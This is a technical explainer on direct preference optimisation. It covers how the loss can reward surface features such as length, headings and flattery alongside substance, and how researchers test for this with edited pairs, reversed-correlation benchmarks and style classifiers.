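# Surface features and underlying preferences in direct preference optimisation

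## What does direct preference optimisation train a model to do?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of documents. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant, so they then train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and, usually, train it on preferences after that. DPO is one way of doing this last step. Its data are preference pairs, each with a prompt and two answers, the better one marked chosen and the other rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI had used for ChatGPT.

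People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, so comparisons are easy to collect. One dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used holds 170,000 conversations with an automated assistant, each ending in two candidate replies and a label for the one that a person preferred. Somebody may have picked a reply because the other one got a date wrong, because its tone was warmer, or, presumably most often, for a mixture of reasons, but the label records only which reply they chose. Winning answers also tend to have things in common besides being better. They may be longer, have more headings, or come from a stronger model with a recognisable style. A model trained on such pairs could learn these shared features instead of what made the winners better. The training loss is a good place to start working out which it learns.

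### From comparisons to scores

To train on comparisons, one needs a rule that connects them with some notion of quality. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of one answer beating another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

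$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has about a 95% chance. The lower-scoring answer is therefore sometimes preferred, which the model treats as noise. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities.

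Reinforcement learning from human feedback applies this rule in two stages, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out side by side with DPO. In the first stage developers train an explicit reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. They adjust it until its numbers make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. In the second stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The quantity to maximise is

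$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, which gives each answer a probability, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before the preference training. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the language model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near its training text, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

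*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback keeps four models in memory at once, compared with two for DPO, and that its reinforcement-learning stage is difficult to tune.

### How DPO does without the reward model

The objective above has an exact solution. Of all possible language models, the one that maximises reward minus penalty is

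$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the score, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is far too many to enumerate, so the formula is hard to use directly.

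Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. If a reward determines a best model, then a model also determines a reward for which it would be the best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt. In the subtraction it cancels. Put the expression into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of the ideal one, and the result is the DPO loss:

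$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimisation trains the model by ordinary gradient descent on a fixed set of preference pairs, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference. It does not need a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

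An answer's implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable. Because the reward measures this change, an answer does not get a higher reward for having been probable from the start. The margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. The loss for a pair depends only on the margin and falls as the margin grows.

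β still governs how far the model strays from its starting point, though less visibly than before. It converts changes in log-probability into score, so with a small β the model has to shift its probabilities a long way to reach a given margin, and with a large β a small shift is enough. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, used 5 for a DPO run on current open data. Such figures are comparable only between runs that compute log-probability in the same way, since some versions of the loss divide it by the length of the answer and need a larger β to compensate.

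Each training step pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3. The model therefore changes most on pairs it ranks the wrong way round and very little on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

### Ten nats

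Suppose β is 0.1 and, since training began, the chosen answer in one pair has gained 5 nats of log-probability while the rejected one has lost 5. (A nat is the unit of log-probability under natural logarithms, and a gain of 5 nats multiplies the probability by about 148.) The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, so the margin is 1. The modelled probability that the chosen answer is preferred is σ(1), or 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. At the start of training, the margin was 0, the probability 0.5 and the loss 0.69.

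The loss does not depend on which tokens the 10 nats came from, because it uses only the log-probability of each whole answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word-sized pieces in which a model writes). For a prompt that asks for a proof, the chosen answer might be valid and use headings and bold key terms, while the rejected answer is one plain paragraph that divides by zero halfway down. Training could make the model more likely to write the valid step and less likely to write the invalid one. It could also leave the model's algebra unchanged and make headings and bold type more likely and plain paragraphs less likely. If either change adds 10 nats, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.31. The loss is also 0.31 if six nats come from the algebra and four from the headings.

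The two changes produce identical losses on the original pair and can be distinguished only on other pairs. Suppose that in a new pair the valid proof is in plain prose and the faulty one has the headings. The model that learned the algebra gives the valid proof the higher implicit reward, while the model that learned the headings gives it to the faulty proof.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, write the same point as an equation, for a simplified language model whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of an answer's features (apart from a normalising term that cancels within a pair). The margin then splits in two:

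$$\text{margin} = \beta\big(\tilde\theta_c^{\top}\Delta\phi_c + \tilde\theta_s^{\top}\Delta\phi_s\big)$$

$\Delta\phi_c$ is the difference between the two answers in substantive features, such as correctness and relevance. $\Delta\phi_s$ is the difference in surface features, which could change without affecting which answer people should prefer. The $\tilde\theta$ terms are the changes in the model's weights from the reference model. The loss depends on the sum of the substantive and surface terms, even though the preference is assumed to depend only on the substantive features.

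### Many explanations for the same labels

A set of labels can fit many different scoring rules equally well, and nothing in the loss favours the rule that people had in mind. Rafailov and colleagues discuss a harmless kind of under-specification. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the preferences, and they prove that it doesn't change the optimal model either. But a score that rewards valid steps and a score that rewards headings differ by more than a constant. If the valid proofs all happened to have headings, the two scores may agree on every training pair, but they still lead to different models.

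This problem differs from wrong labels, where the judge picks the worse answer. Rafailov and colleagues met a likely source of wrong labels in their own evaluation. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they switched to a prompt that also asked which summary was more concise. Had the simple prompt's verdicts been used as training data, DPO would have favoured length because the labels did, and a better judge would have fixed the problem. A better judge would not help in the proof example, because the label is already right and the headings still lower the loss. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post from the *Selective Tie Learning* group that explains their earlier theoretical work, draws the same distinction. It describes their target as goal misgeneralisation, where a model learns the wrong aim from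 correct data, rather than reward misspecification, where the data itself rewards the wrong thing.

This is also not quite overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised quirks of its training sample, so it does worse on fresh pairs from the same source than on the training pairs, and more data helps. A model that has learned to favour headings also does well on fresh pairs, as long as headings still accompany the good answers. It makes errors under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. In the experiment described in the group's post, a neural network trained with DPO was tested on pairs that reversed the usual link between surface features and quality. Its accuracy was around 25% after both 2,000 and 128,000 training pairs.

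*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026), which reports that experiment, makes the stronger claim that unlimited data would not help either. However, DPO is a Bradley-Terry model in another form, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that it inherits that model's consistency under suitable assumptions about the data, meaning that it recovers the right scores given enough pairs. If people choose by substance alone, with exactly the noise that Bradley and Terry assumed, and the pairs include enough valid proofs without headings and faulty proofs with them to separate the two features, then the weight on headings should shrink to zero. The theorem of Moya and colleagues allows for this exception because it holds only that surface features "generically" keep some weight, in an approximation where margins stay small. Real preference data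 could fall outside the exception in several ways. For example, a dataset may contain hardly any valid proofs without headings, or its labels may have no noise, which is also a departure from Bradley-Terry. We cannot determine from the algebra how far real data departs from these assumptions or how much that matters.

### Where DPO stands in current training

By 2025 many developers of reasoning models had dropped preference training, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Olmo 3*, but they included it in their own training. Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which also published the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can see what each stage did. The models go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that mostly uses tasks with checkable answers.

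Other open recipes use DPO at different points in training. *Thomson* (2026) uses two rounds of DPO before reinforcement learning and has no separate supervised fine-tuning stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) applies DPO to its larger model after a reinforcement-learning stage, first on a static dataset and then online, with the model writing new answers for the pairs during training.

Preference data need not come from a person comparing two replies, and much of Olmo 3's did not. For the version of the model that reasons at length before answering, Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs without anyone judging the individual answers. Qwen3 32B, a fairly capable model, wrote every chosen answer, and Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller one, wrote every rejected answer. Ettinger and colleagues had found that training Olmo 3 to imitate more of the larger model's answers made it worse, but training it on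 the contrast between those answers and bad ones made it better. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the data for the version that answers directly includes 125,000 pairs built in the same large-against-small way and another 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1. Ettinger and colleagues also adjusted answer lengths in this version's data to encourage concise replies, so they evidently did not expect the labels alone to produce the right length.

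The results are evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that DPO teaches only appearance. On a selection of tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 72.7 after DPO. It averaged 71.9 with reinforcement learning but no DPO, and 74.1 with both, though Ettinger and colleagues ran each of these tests only once. In the 32-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the score on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which gives no marks for formatting, from 66.2 to 70.7. It also raised the score on AlpacaEval, where a language model acts as judge, from 69.1 to 78.6, but lowered the score on a test of following precise instructions from 37.0 to 34.4. The AlpacaEval gain is harder to interpret. The chosen answers in this data differ from the rejected ones in every way that a 32-billion-parameter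 model's writing differs from a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, from the correctness of the algebra to the phrasing, and the judge may have rewarded any of these differences.

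## How can one tell whether a model learned the reason for a preference or its appearance?

One has to decide which properties of an answer count as its appearance before judging whether a gain like Olmo 3's on AlpacaEval reflects better answers or only a different look.

### The invariance test

Moya and colleagues call a property of an answer a surface feature if changing it, while keeping the substance fixed, leaves people's preferences the same. If an answer explains that exercise strengthens the heart and reduces stress, doubling its length with filler adds nothing a reader could want. Deleting the headings from a valid proof leaves it valid, and agreeing with the user's opinion does not make the facts that follow more accurate. Length, headings and agreement therefore look like surface features, at least in these examples.

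The definition often fails to describe what people actually choose. Moya and colleagues themselves mention annotators who prefer longer or more formal answers with the same content. They call such features spurious because length and formality should not determine how the model behaves, even if they sway annotators. The definition therefore depends on a view about which preference is right, and people can disagree about that.

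Headings and lists are an obvious point of disagreement, since readers may want them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 preference pairs from the training data of several reward models. When only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. This could mean that the better answers tended to have lists, but the researchers also had people compare versions of the same answer with more and less structure. Models picked the structured version in 89.5% of cases. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases, so people must usually have picked the structured version too.

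It helps to separate three cases:

- **People value the feature itself.** Headings make a long set of instructions easier to use, so removing them makes the answer worse. A model that learned to put headings there learned something correct.
- **Quality produces the feature.** A complete answer usually needs more words than an incomplete one, but padding an incomplete answer does not complete it. Length is a surface feature here, although it accompanies quality for a good reason.
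- **The feature only accompanies the label.** If one model wrote all the chosen answers, its favourite phrases predict the label. They would stop predicting it if another model had written those answers.

A feature can be a reason to prefer a response to one prompt but not to another. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to a label, such as punctuation in a review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as negation. An ideal model ignores the punctuation but has to use the negation, even though the word "not" alone doesn't determine whether a review is positive. Headings seem closer to negation, because they help in a manual but would be out of place in a letter of condolence. The error to look for is therefore a preference for headings regardless of the prompt.

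*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes between measuring whether a feature predicts the label and measuring whether changing the feature would change the label. For example, length can predict the label very well in a dataset where padding an answer would never make it the preferred answer.

### Editing one feature

The most direct test is to compare a model's scores for two versions of an answer that differ in one feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate the feature, and three people judged each pair. Exaggerating a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so people on average slightly disliked the exaggerated answers that the reward models tended to score higher.

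The reported 39.4% rate of disagreement between models and the human majority is harder to interpret. If two answers are equally good, the majority of three judges is close to random, and even a model with no preference between them would disagree with it about half the time. Comparing how often the model and the people pick the exaggerated version is more informative.

For a model trained with DPO, the implicit rewards replace the reward model's scores. Moya and colleagues take a set of ties, compute the margin on each, and average the squares. Squaring stops a preference for the longer answer in one tie from cancelling a preference for the shorter answer in another. The average is zero only if the model is indifferent on every tie, but its size doesn't show which version the model favours.

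The editing is the weak point, because a language model asked to change one property changes others as well, as *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so the reward model seemed to penalise opening vowels. But when GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the earlier rise must have come from the corrected spelling. Reber and colleagues therefore compare the two rewrites with each other and leave out the original, since both rewrites contain the same side effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues built their pairs in this way.

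With this correction, the measured effect of length on several leading reward models shrank considerably. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of comparing the average scores of long and short answers, which differ in much besides length. This is evidence against the usual account of length bias, but length is a hard case for their method, which assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions. A rewriter may add facts when lengthening an answer and drop them when shortening it. The method also does not measure how a language model would behave after training on those scores, as Reber and colleagues acknowledge.

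### Reversing the correlation

A second approach is to build a test set in which the surface feature no longer accompanies the better answer, or accompanies the worse one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains correct and incorrect answers to 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the "easy" comparisons, the same style as the incorrect answer in the "normal" ones, and the less elaborate style in the "hard" ones.

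A model that ignored style would get about the same accuracy on all three. Most of the models in the top 20 did not:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (explicit reward model, best average) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| tulu-2-dpo-13b (scored by implicit reward) | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The tulu model gets two thirds of the style-matched pairs right, so it can tell correct answers from incorrect ones to some extent. When the incorrect answer looks more elaborate, it does worse than chance. SOLAR, by contrast, does better when the correct answer is the plainer one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) still uses the benchmark and also interprets a high easy score with a low hard score as reliance on length or Markdown.

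But the hard pairs sometimes differ in more than style. In the general-knowledge section, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351, so the concise answers must leave a lot out. A reader might reasonably prefer a full answer with one mistake to a single correct sentence. This explanation works less well in mathematics, where the concise solutions average 319 tokens and the incorrect solutions reach the wrong result. The Skywork model's accuracy on the hard mathematics pairs was 28.4%.

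### Predicting the label from style alone

One can also test the data before training anything. If a classifier that sees only style can pick out the chosen answers, then DPO has a shortcut available. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, define a score for one feature that an answer either has or lacks. The classifier picks the answer that has the feature and guesses when both or neither have it. If the feature appears in a share $p_{\text{chosen}}$ of chosen answers and a share $p_{\text{rejected}}$ of rejected ones, its accuracy is

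$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,\big|p_{\text{chosen}}-p_{\text{rejected}}\big|$$

The absolute value covers features that are commoner in rejected answers, where the classifier picks the answer without the feature.

Suppose 80% of chosen answers have headings and 30% of rejected answers do. If the two answers in a pair are independent, only the chosen one has headings in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and only the rejected one does in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. In the remaining 38%, the classifier guesses and is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore 56% + 19% = 75%, which matches the formula ½ + ½ × 0.5. On the pairs where headings differ, it is right 56 times out of 62, or about 90% of the time.

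Curci and colleagues assume independence in their proof, but the formula holds without it. If headings appeared in the rejected answer only when the chosen answer also had them, 50% of pairs would have headings only in the chosen answer, and the classifier would guess on the other 50%. Its accuracy would again be 75%.

A score of 50% over a whole dataset does not rule out a shortcut. Suppose headings appear in 80% of chosen and 30% of rejected answers to mathematics prompts, and the reverse is true for an equal number of coding prompts. Headings then appear in 55% of both chosen and rejected answers overall, and the score is 50%. A model that can distinguish mathematics prompts from coding prompts could still use headings to identify the chosen answer 75% of the time for each type. Curci and colleagues make this point more generally and conclude that surface features have to be checked separately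 for each type of prompt.

Several features together can predict a preference label better than one can. Curci and colleagues gave a simple classifier 11 formatting features and no information about length, and for one fixed pair of generators it separated chosen from rejected answers to mathematics problems perfectly. Some of the markers may have been part of the required answer format. Curci and colleagues argue that such markers would appear in chosen and rejected answers alike and so predict nothing, but this is true only if both generators follow the format equally well. A weaker model may omit a required marker, and its absence is then evidence of a worse answer. A style-only classifier finds features that predict the label, but it can't distinguish features that quality produces from features that merely accompany the label, and it doesn't show that a model trained on the data used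 any of them.

### Rewording and translating answers

Someone who prefers an answer for its content should still prefer it when it is reworded or translated. A tester can therefore paraphrase or translate both answers and check whether the model's ranking changes. If it does, the model was probably relying on the wording. *RMGAP* (2026) similarly paraphrases the prompt and measures how stable a reward model's ranking of four answers is.

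A ranking that stays the same after rewording is only partial evidence that the model learned the reason for a preference, because some surface features survive rewording. A translated answer normally keeps its headings and remains longer than the answer it is compared with, so a model that favours long answers could rank the two the same way in both languages. A ranking that changes is also ambiguous, because the rewording may have lost something important or the model may be worse at the second language.

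### Margins, benchmarks and rankings

The training run itself provides evidence. If the margin keeps rising while scores on outside benchmarks stay flat, the model is getting better at telling chosen from rejected answers but not at the tasks. Curci and colleagues found this pattern with fixed generator pairs. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, was about 27% higher with these pairs than with data from many generators judged by an LLM, but the models trained on the fixed pairs gained less on benchmarks.

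They interpret this as learning from style, which fits their classifier result, but the same curves could have other causes. An LLM judge's labels are presumably noisier than labels assigned by model size, and noisy labels are harder to predict whatever the model learns. The loss also allows the margin to grow without the model becoming more likely to write the chosen answer, whether it is using style or substance to tell the two apart. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports that in later stages of DPO the chosen answers' rewards stopped growing while the rejected answers' rewards fell sharply.

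Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had already found a gap between the loss and the model's behaviour. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, they measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. They also trained models with DPO and tracked the training pairs that the reference model had ranked the wrong way round. When the loss on held-out pairs was at its lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of these training pairs.

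Ranking accuracy differs from reward accuracy because DPO trains the change from the reference model. Suppose the reference model in the ten-nat example had favoured the rejected answer by 50 nats. After training, that answer would still be ahead by 40. With β at 0.1, the margin would have to reach 5 to reverse that ranking, and the loss would have to fall to about 0.007, by which point the training signal for the pair has almost vanished. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, if the reference model favours the rejected answer by $c$ nats, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the loss is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$.

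Gaps of this size need not reflect a judgement about quality. Every extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so a long chosen answer is at a disadvantage to a short rejected one. On one dataset, the ranking accuracy of Zephyr-7B-DPO rose from 42% to 54% when Chen and colleagues divided the log-probabilities by length. Both figures were far below the 98% or 99% they calculated for a perfectly optimised model at a mid-range value of β.

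A model can write good answers without giving one particular long, good answer a higher probability than one particular short, bad one, so low ranking accuracy does not show that the model learned the appearance of a preference rather than the reason for it. In Chen and colleagues' DPO run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Low ranking accuracy does show that a falling loss need not make a model more likely to write the chosen answer than the rejected one.

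The percentages come from models released by 2024 and may not hold for current ones. Later work has taken up the finding. *FocalPO* (2025) proposes concentrating on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) lists the difficulty of correcting wrong rankings among DPO's known weaknesses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a small case with three possible answers, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. DPO made the best answer the least likely of the three, but made it the most likely when the data had equal numbers of comparisons for each pair of answers. The failure therefore depended on which comparisons the data contained.

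### Adjusted win rates and biased judges

Most people care about the answers a model writes, rather than the probabilities it assigns to answers written by others. The usual measure of those answers is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline model's. Length and formatting can inflate the win rate, so evaluators can fit a regression that predicts each verdict from the models being compared and the difference in style, then estimate the win rate for answers of equal length and formatting. AlpacaEval has a length-controlled version, and Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers, adjusts for both length and Markdown.

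If a model wins 60% of comparisons before adjustment for length and 52% after it, the 8-point drop could reflect the judge's preference for long answers. But if the model's answers were longer because they covered more, the adjustment could have removed a real difference in quality. The regression also doesn't correct for biases it leaves out, such as a preference for flattery.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that adjusted win rates track reliance on style. They studied four reward models and the language models trained on them by reinforcement learning. When a reward model did better on the hard pairs, its language model's score dropped less under style adjustment. The trend is in the expected direction, but it is based on only four reward models.

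The judge is usually another language model, so it may share the bias that the evaluator wants to detect. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models preferred the more flattering version of an answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If DPO made a model more flattering and changed nothing else, a judge that preferred flattery 80% of the time would give the new model an 80% win rate over the old one, while people would give it about 50%. Adjusting for length would not correct this if the flattering answers were not longer than the others.

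If the same judge also labelled the training pairs, testing the model on new pairs labelled by that judge would not expose the problem either, because both the model and the judge favour flattery. Even when the training labels came from another source and were correct, a judge biased towards headings will count a model's new habit of adding them as an improvement. Curci and colleagues also list a bias towards answers from generators that resemble the judge, which could favour a model trained to imitate such a generator's style. Benchmarks with checkable answers avoid these problems because a program can run the code or compare the final number, but they leave out open-ended requests such as advice and summaries.

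## Why would the training loss reward features that only accompany quality?

Moya and colleagues argue that pairs separating headings from valid reasoning usually fail to teach a model that headings don't matter, however many pairs there are. Their argument is mostly linear algebra, and two features are enough to follow it. It also shows when the earlier exception for people who choose by substance alone applies.

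### DPO as logistic regression

Moya and colleagues use a simplified language model based on weighted sums of features, which they call a log-linear policy. For this model, the DPO loss depends on a pair only through $\Delta\phi$, the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^{\top}\Delta\phi)$, where $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights from the reference model. This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements.

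Suppose there are two features, correctness and length, and length is a surface feature. Two averages over the training pairs determine most of what follows:

$$\mu=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}]=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4\\0.4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

On average, the chosen answer is 0.5 units more correct and 0.3 units longer than the rejected one. Each feature is scaled so that its average squared difference is 1. The 0.4 is the average product of the two differences, and it is positive because the more correct answer in a pair also tends to be the longer one. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers flips the sign of both differences but leaves their product unchanged, so the labels affect $\mu$ but not $\Sigma$.

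For one pair, the gradient of the loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\Delta\phi$. Every margin is zero at the start of training, so $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ is ½ for every pair and the average gradient is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu$. Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction, which is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu=\frac{\beta}{2}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

The first step therefore adds 60% as much weight to length as to correctness. It does so whether people chose the longer answers for their length or their correctness, because $\mu$ is the same in both cases.

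That need not last. As the weights grow, the margins move away from zero and the pairs stop contributing equally. For small margins, $\sigma(-z)$ is approximately $\tfrac12-\tfrac{z}{4}$, which makes the average gradient $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu+\tfrac{\beta^2}{4}\Sigma\tilde\theta$. It reaches zero when

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

In the example, measuring the weights in units of $2/\beta$, this gives two equations:

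$$\tilde\theta_c+0.4\,\tilde\theta_s=0.5,\qquad 0.4\,\tilde\theta_c+\tilde\theta_s=0.3$$

The solution is a weight of 0.45 on correctness and 0.12 on length. Length has about a quarter of the weight of correctness, down from 60% at the first step, because correctness already accounts for some of the length of the winning answers. Changing β rescales both weights by the same factor, so a stronger penalty for leaving the reference model does not make the trained model rely less on length relative to correctness, at least once training has converged.

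The outcome depends a good deal on how much longer the winning answers are. The table keeps everything else in the example fixed.

| Average length difference | Weight on correctness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.24 |

### Mean bias and correlation leakage

Moya and colleagues split the surface weight into two terms. With a single feature of each kind and unit second moments, as here, their formula becomes

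$$\tilde\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\left[\left(1+\frac{\Sigma_{sc}^2}{1-\Sigma_{sc}^2}\right)\mu_s-\frac{\Sigma_{sc}}{1-\Sigma_{sc}^2}\,\mu_c\right]$$

They call the term with $\mu_s$ mean bias and the term with $\mu_c$ correlation leakage. Mean bias is present whenever chosen answers have more of the surface feature than rejected ones on average, and it would be the only term if length and correctness were unrelated within pairs. Correlation leakage can be present even when chosen and rejected answers are equally long on average, if length and correctness are related within pairs. In the top row of the table, mean bias contributes 0.36 and leakage contributes −0.24, for a total of 0.12.

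When length and correctness go together, leakage pushes the weight on length down, because the leakage term has a minus sign. Moya and colleagues describe leakage as weight meant for substantive features spilling into surface ones, which wrongly suggests that a model would come to prefer length because it prefers correctness.

The bottom row of the table shows leakage in isolation. More correct answers tend to be longer, yet chosen answers are no longer on average than rejected ones. The simplest explanation is that the shorter of two equally correct answers tends to win, so the model learns to penalise length. A developer could create such data by accident, for example by discarding pairs until chosen and rejected answers had the same average length, while good answers still tended to be longer. Equal average lengths therefore do not guarantee that a model will ignore length.

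All of this assumes small margins. Moya and colleagues calculate that the straight-line approximation to the logistic function is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1 and by less than 0.12 for margins up to 2. The typical margin in the top row of the table is about 1, so the example is already near the limit. A model that is 95% confident in a label has a margin of 3, well beyond that limit. In simulations with larger margins, Moya and colleagues found that the formula underestimated the size of the surface weights, and that scaling all the weights up by a common factor restored the fit.

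### What more data changes

A model trained on a finite sample makes errors for two reasons. Its weights differ from those that unlimited training data would give, and even those weights may not be the best ones for the pairs it meets in use. Moya and colleagues write the total error under distribution shift as the sum of these two parts. If $J_Q$ is the average log-probability that a model gives to the correct choice on the new pairs, then

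$$J_Q(\theta_Q^{*})-J_Q(\hat\theta)=\underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q^{*})-J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift}}+\underbrace{J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})-J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the trained model, $\theta_{\text{train}}$ is what it would become with unlimited training pairs, and $\theta_Q^{*}$ is the best model for the new pairs. They prove that the estimation part shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, apart from a small remainder due to regularisation. The shift part does not depend on the number of pairs, so collecting more from the same source cannot reduce it.

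The size of the shift part depends on both the surface weight and how the surface feature changes. In the top row of the table, the average margin is 0.52. If winning answers in use were 0.3 units shorter than losing ones instead of 0.3 units longer, with the same difference in correctness, the average margin would fall to 0.38. That is a real loss, but the model would still score the better answer higher on average. If winning answers were still 0.3 units longer, the weight on length would do no harm by this measure, as Moya and colleagues acknowledge.

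The decomposition alone does not establish the claim by Moya and colleagues that unlimited data would not help, because although more data does not change the shift part, that part could already be zero. The claim also requires the surface weight to be nonzero with unlimited data, and the argument for that relies on the word "generically".

### When the surface weight vanishes

In their theorem, Moya and colleagues show that the surface weight is generically nonzero if there is mean bias or a correlation between the two kinds of feature. They explain in an appendix that "generically" means outside a set of problems with measure zero. Their proof allows for the two terms to cancel exactly, as in the middle row of the table, but they treat this as a coincidence that would not occur in a typical dataset.

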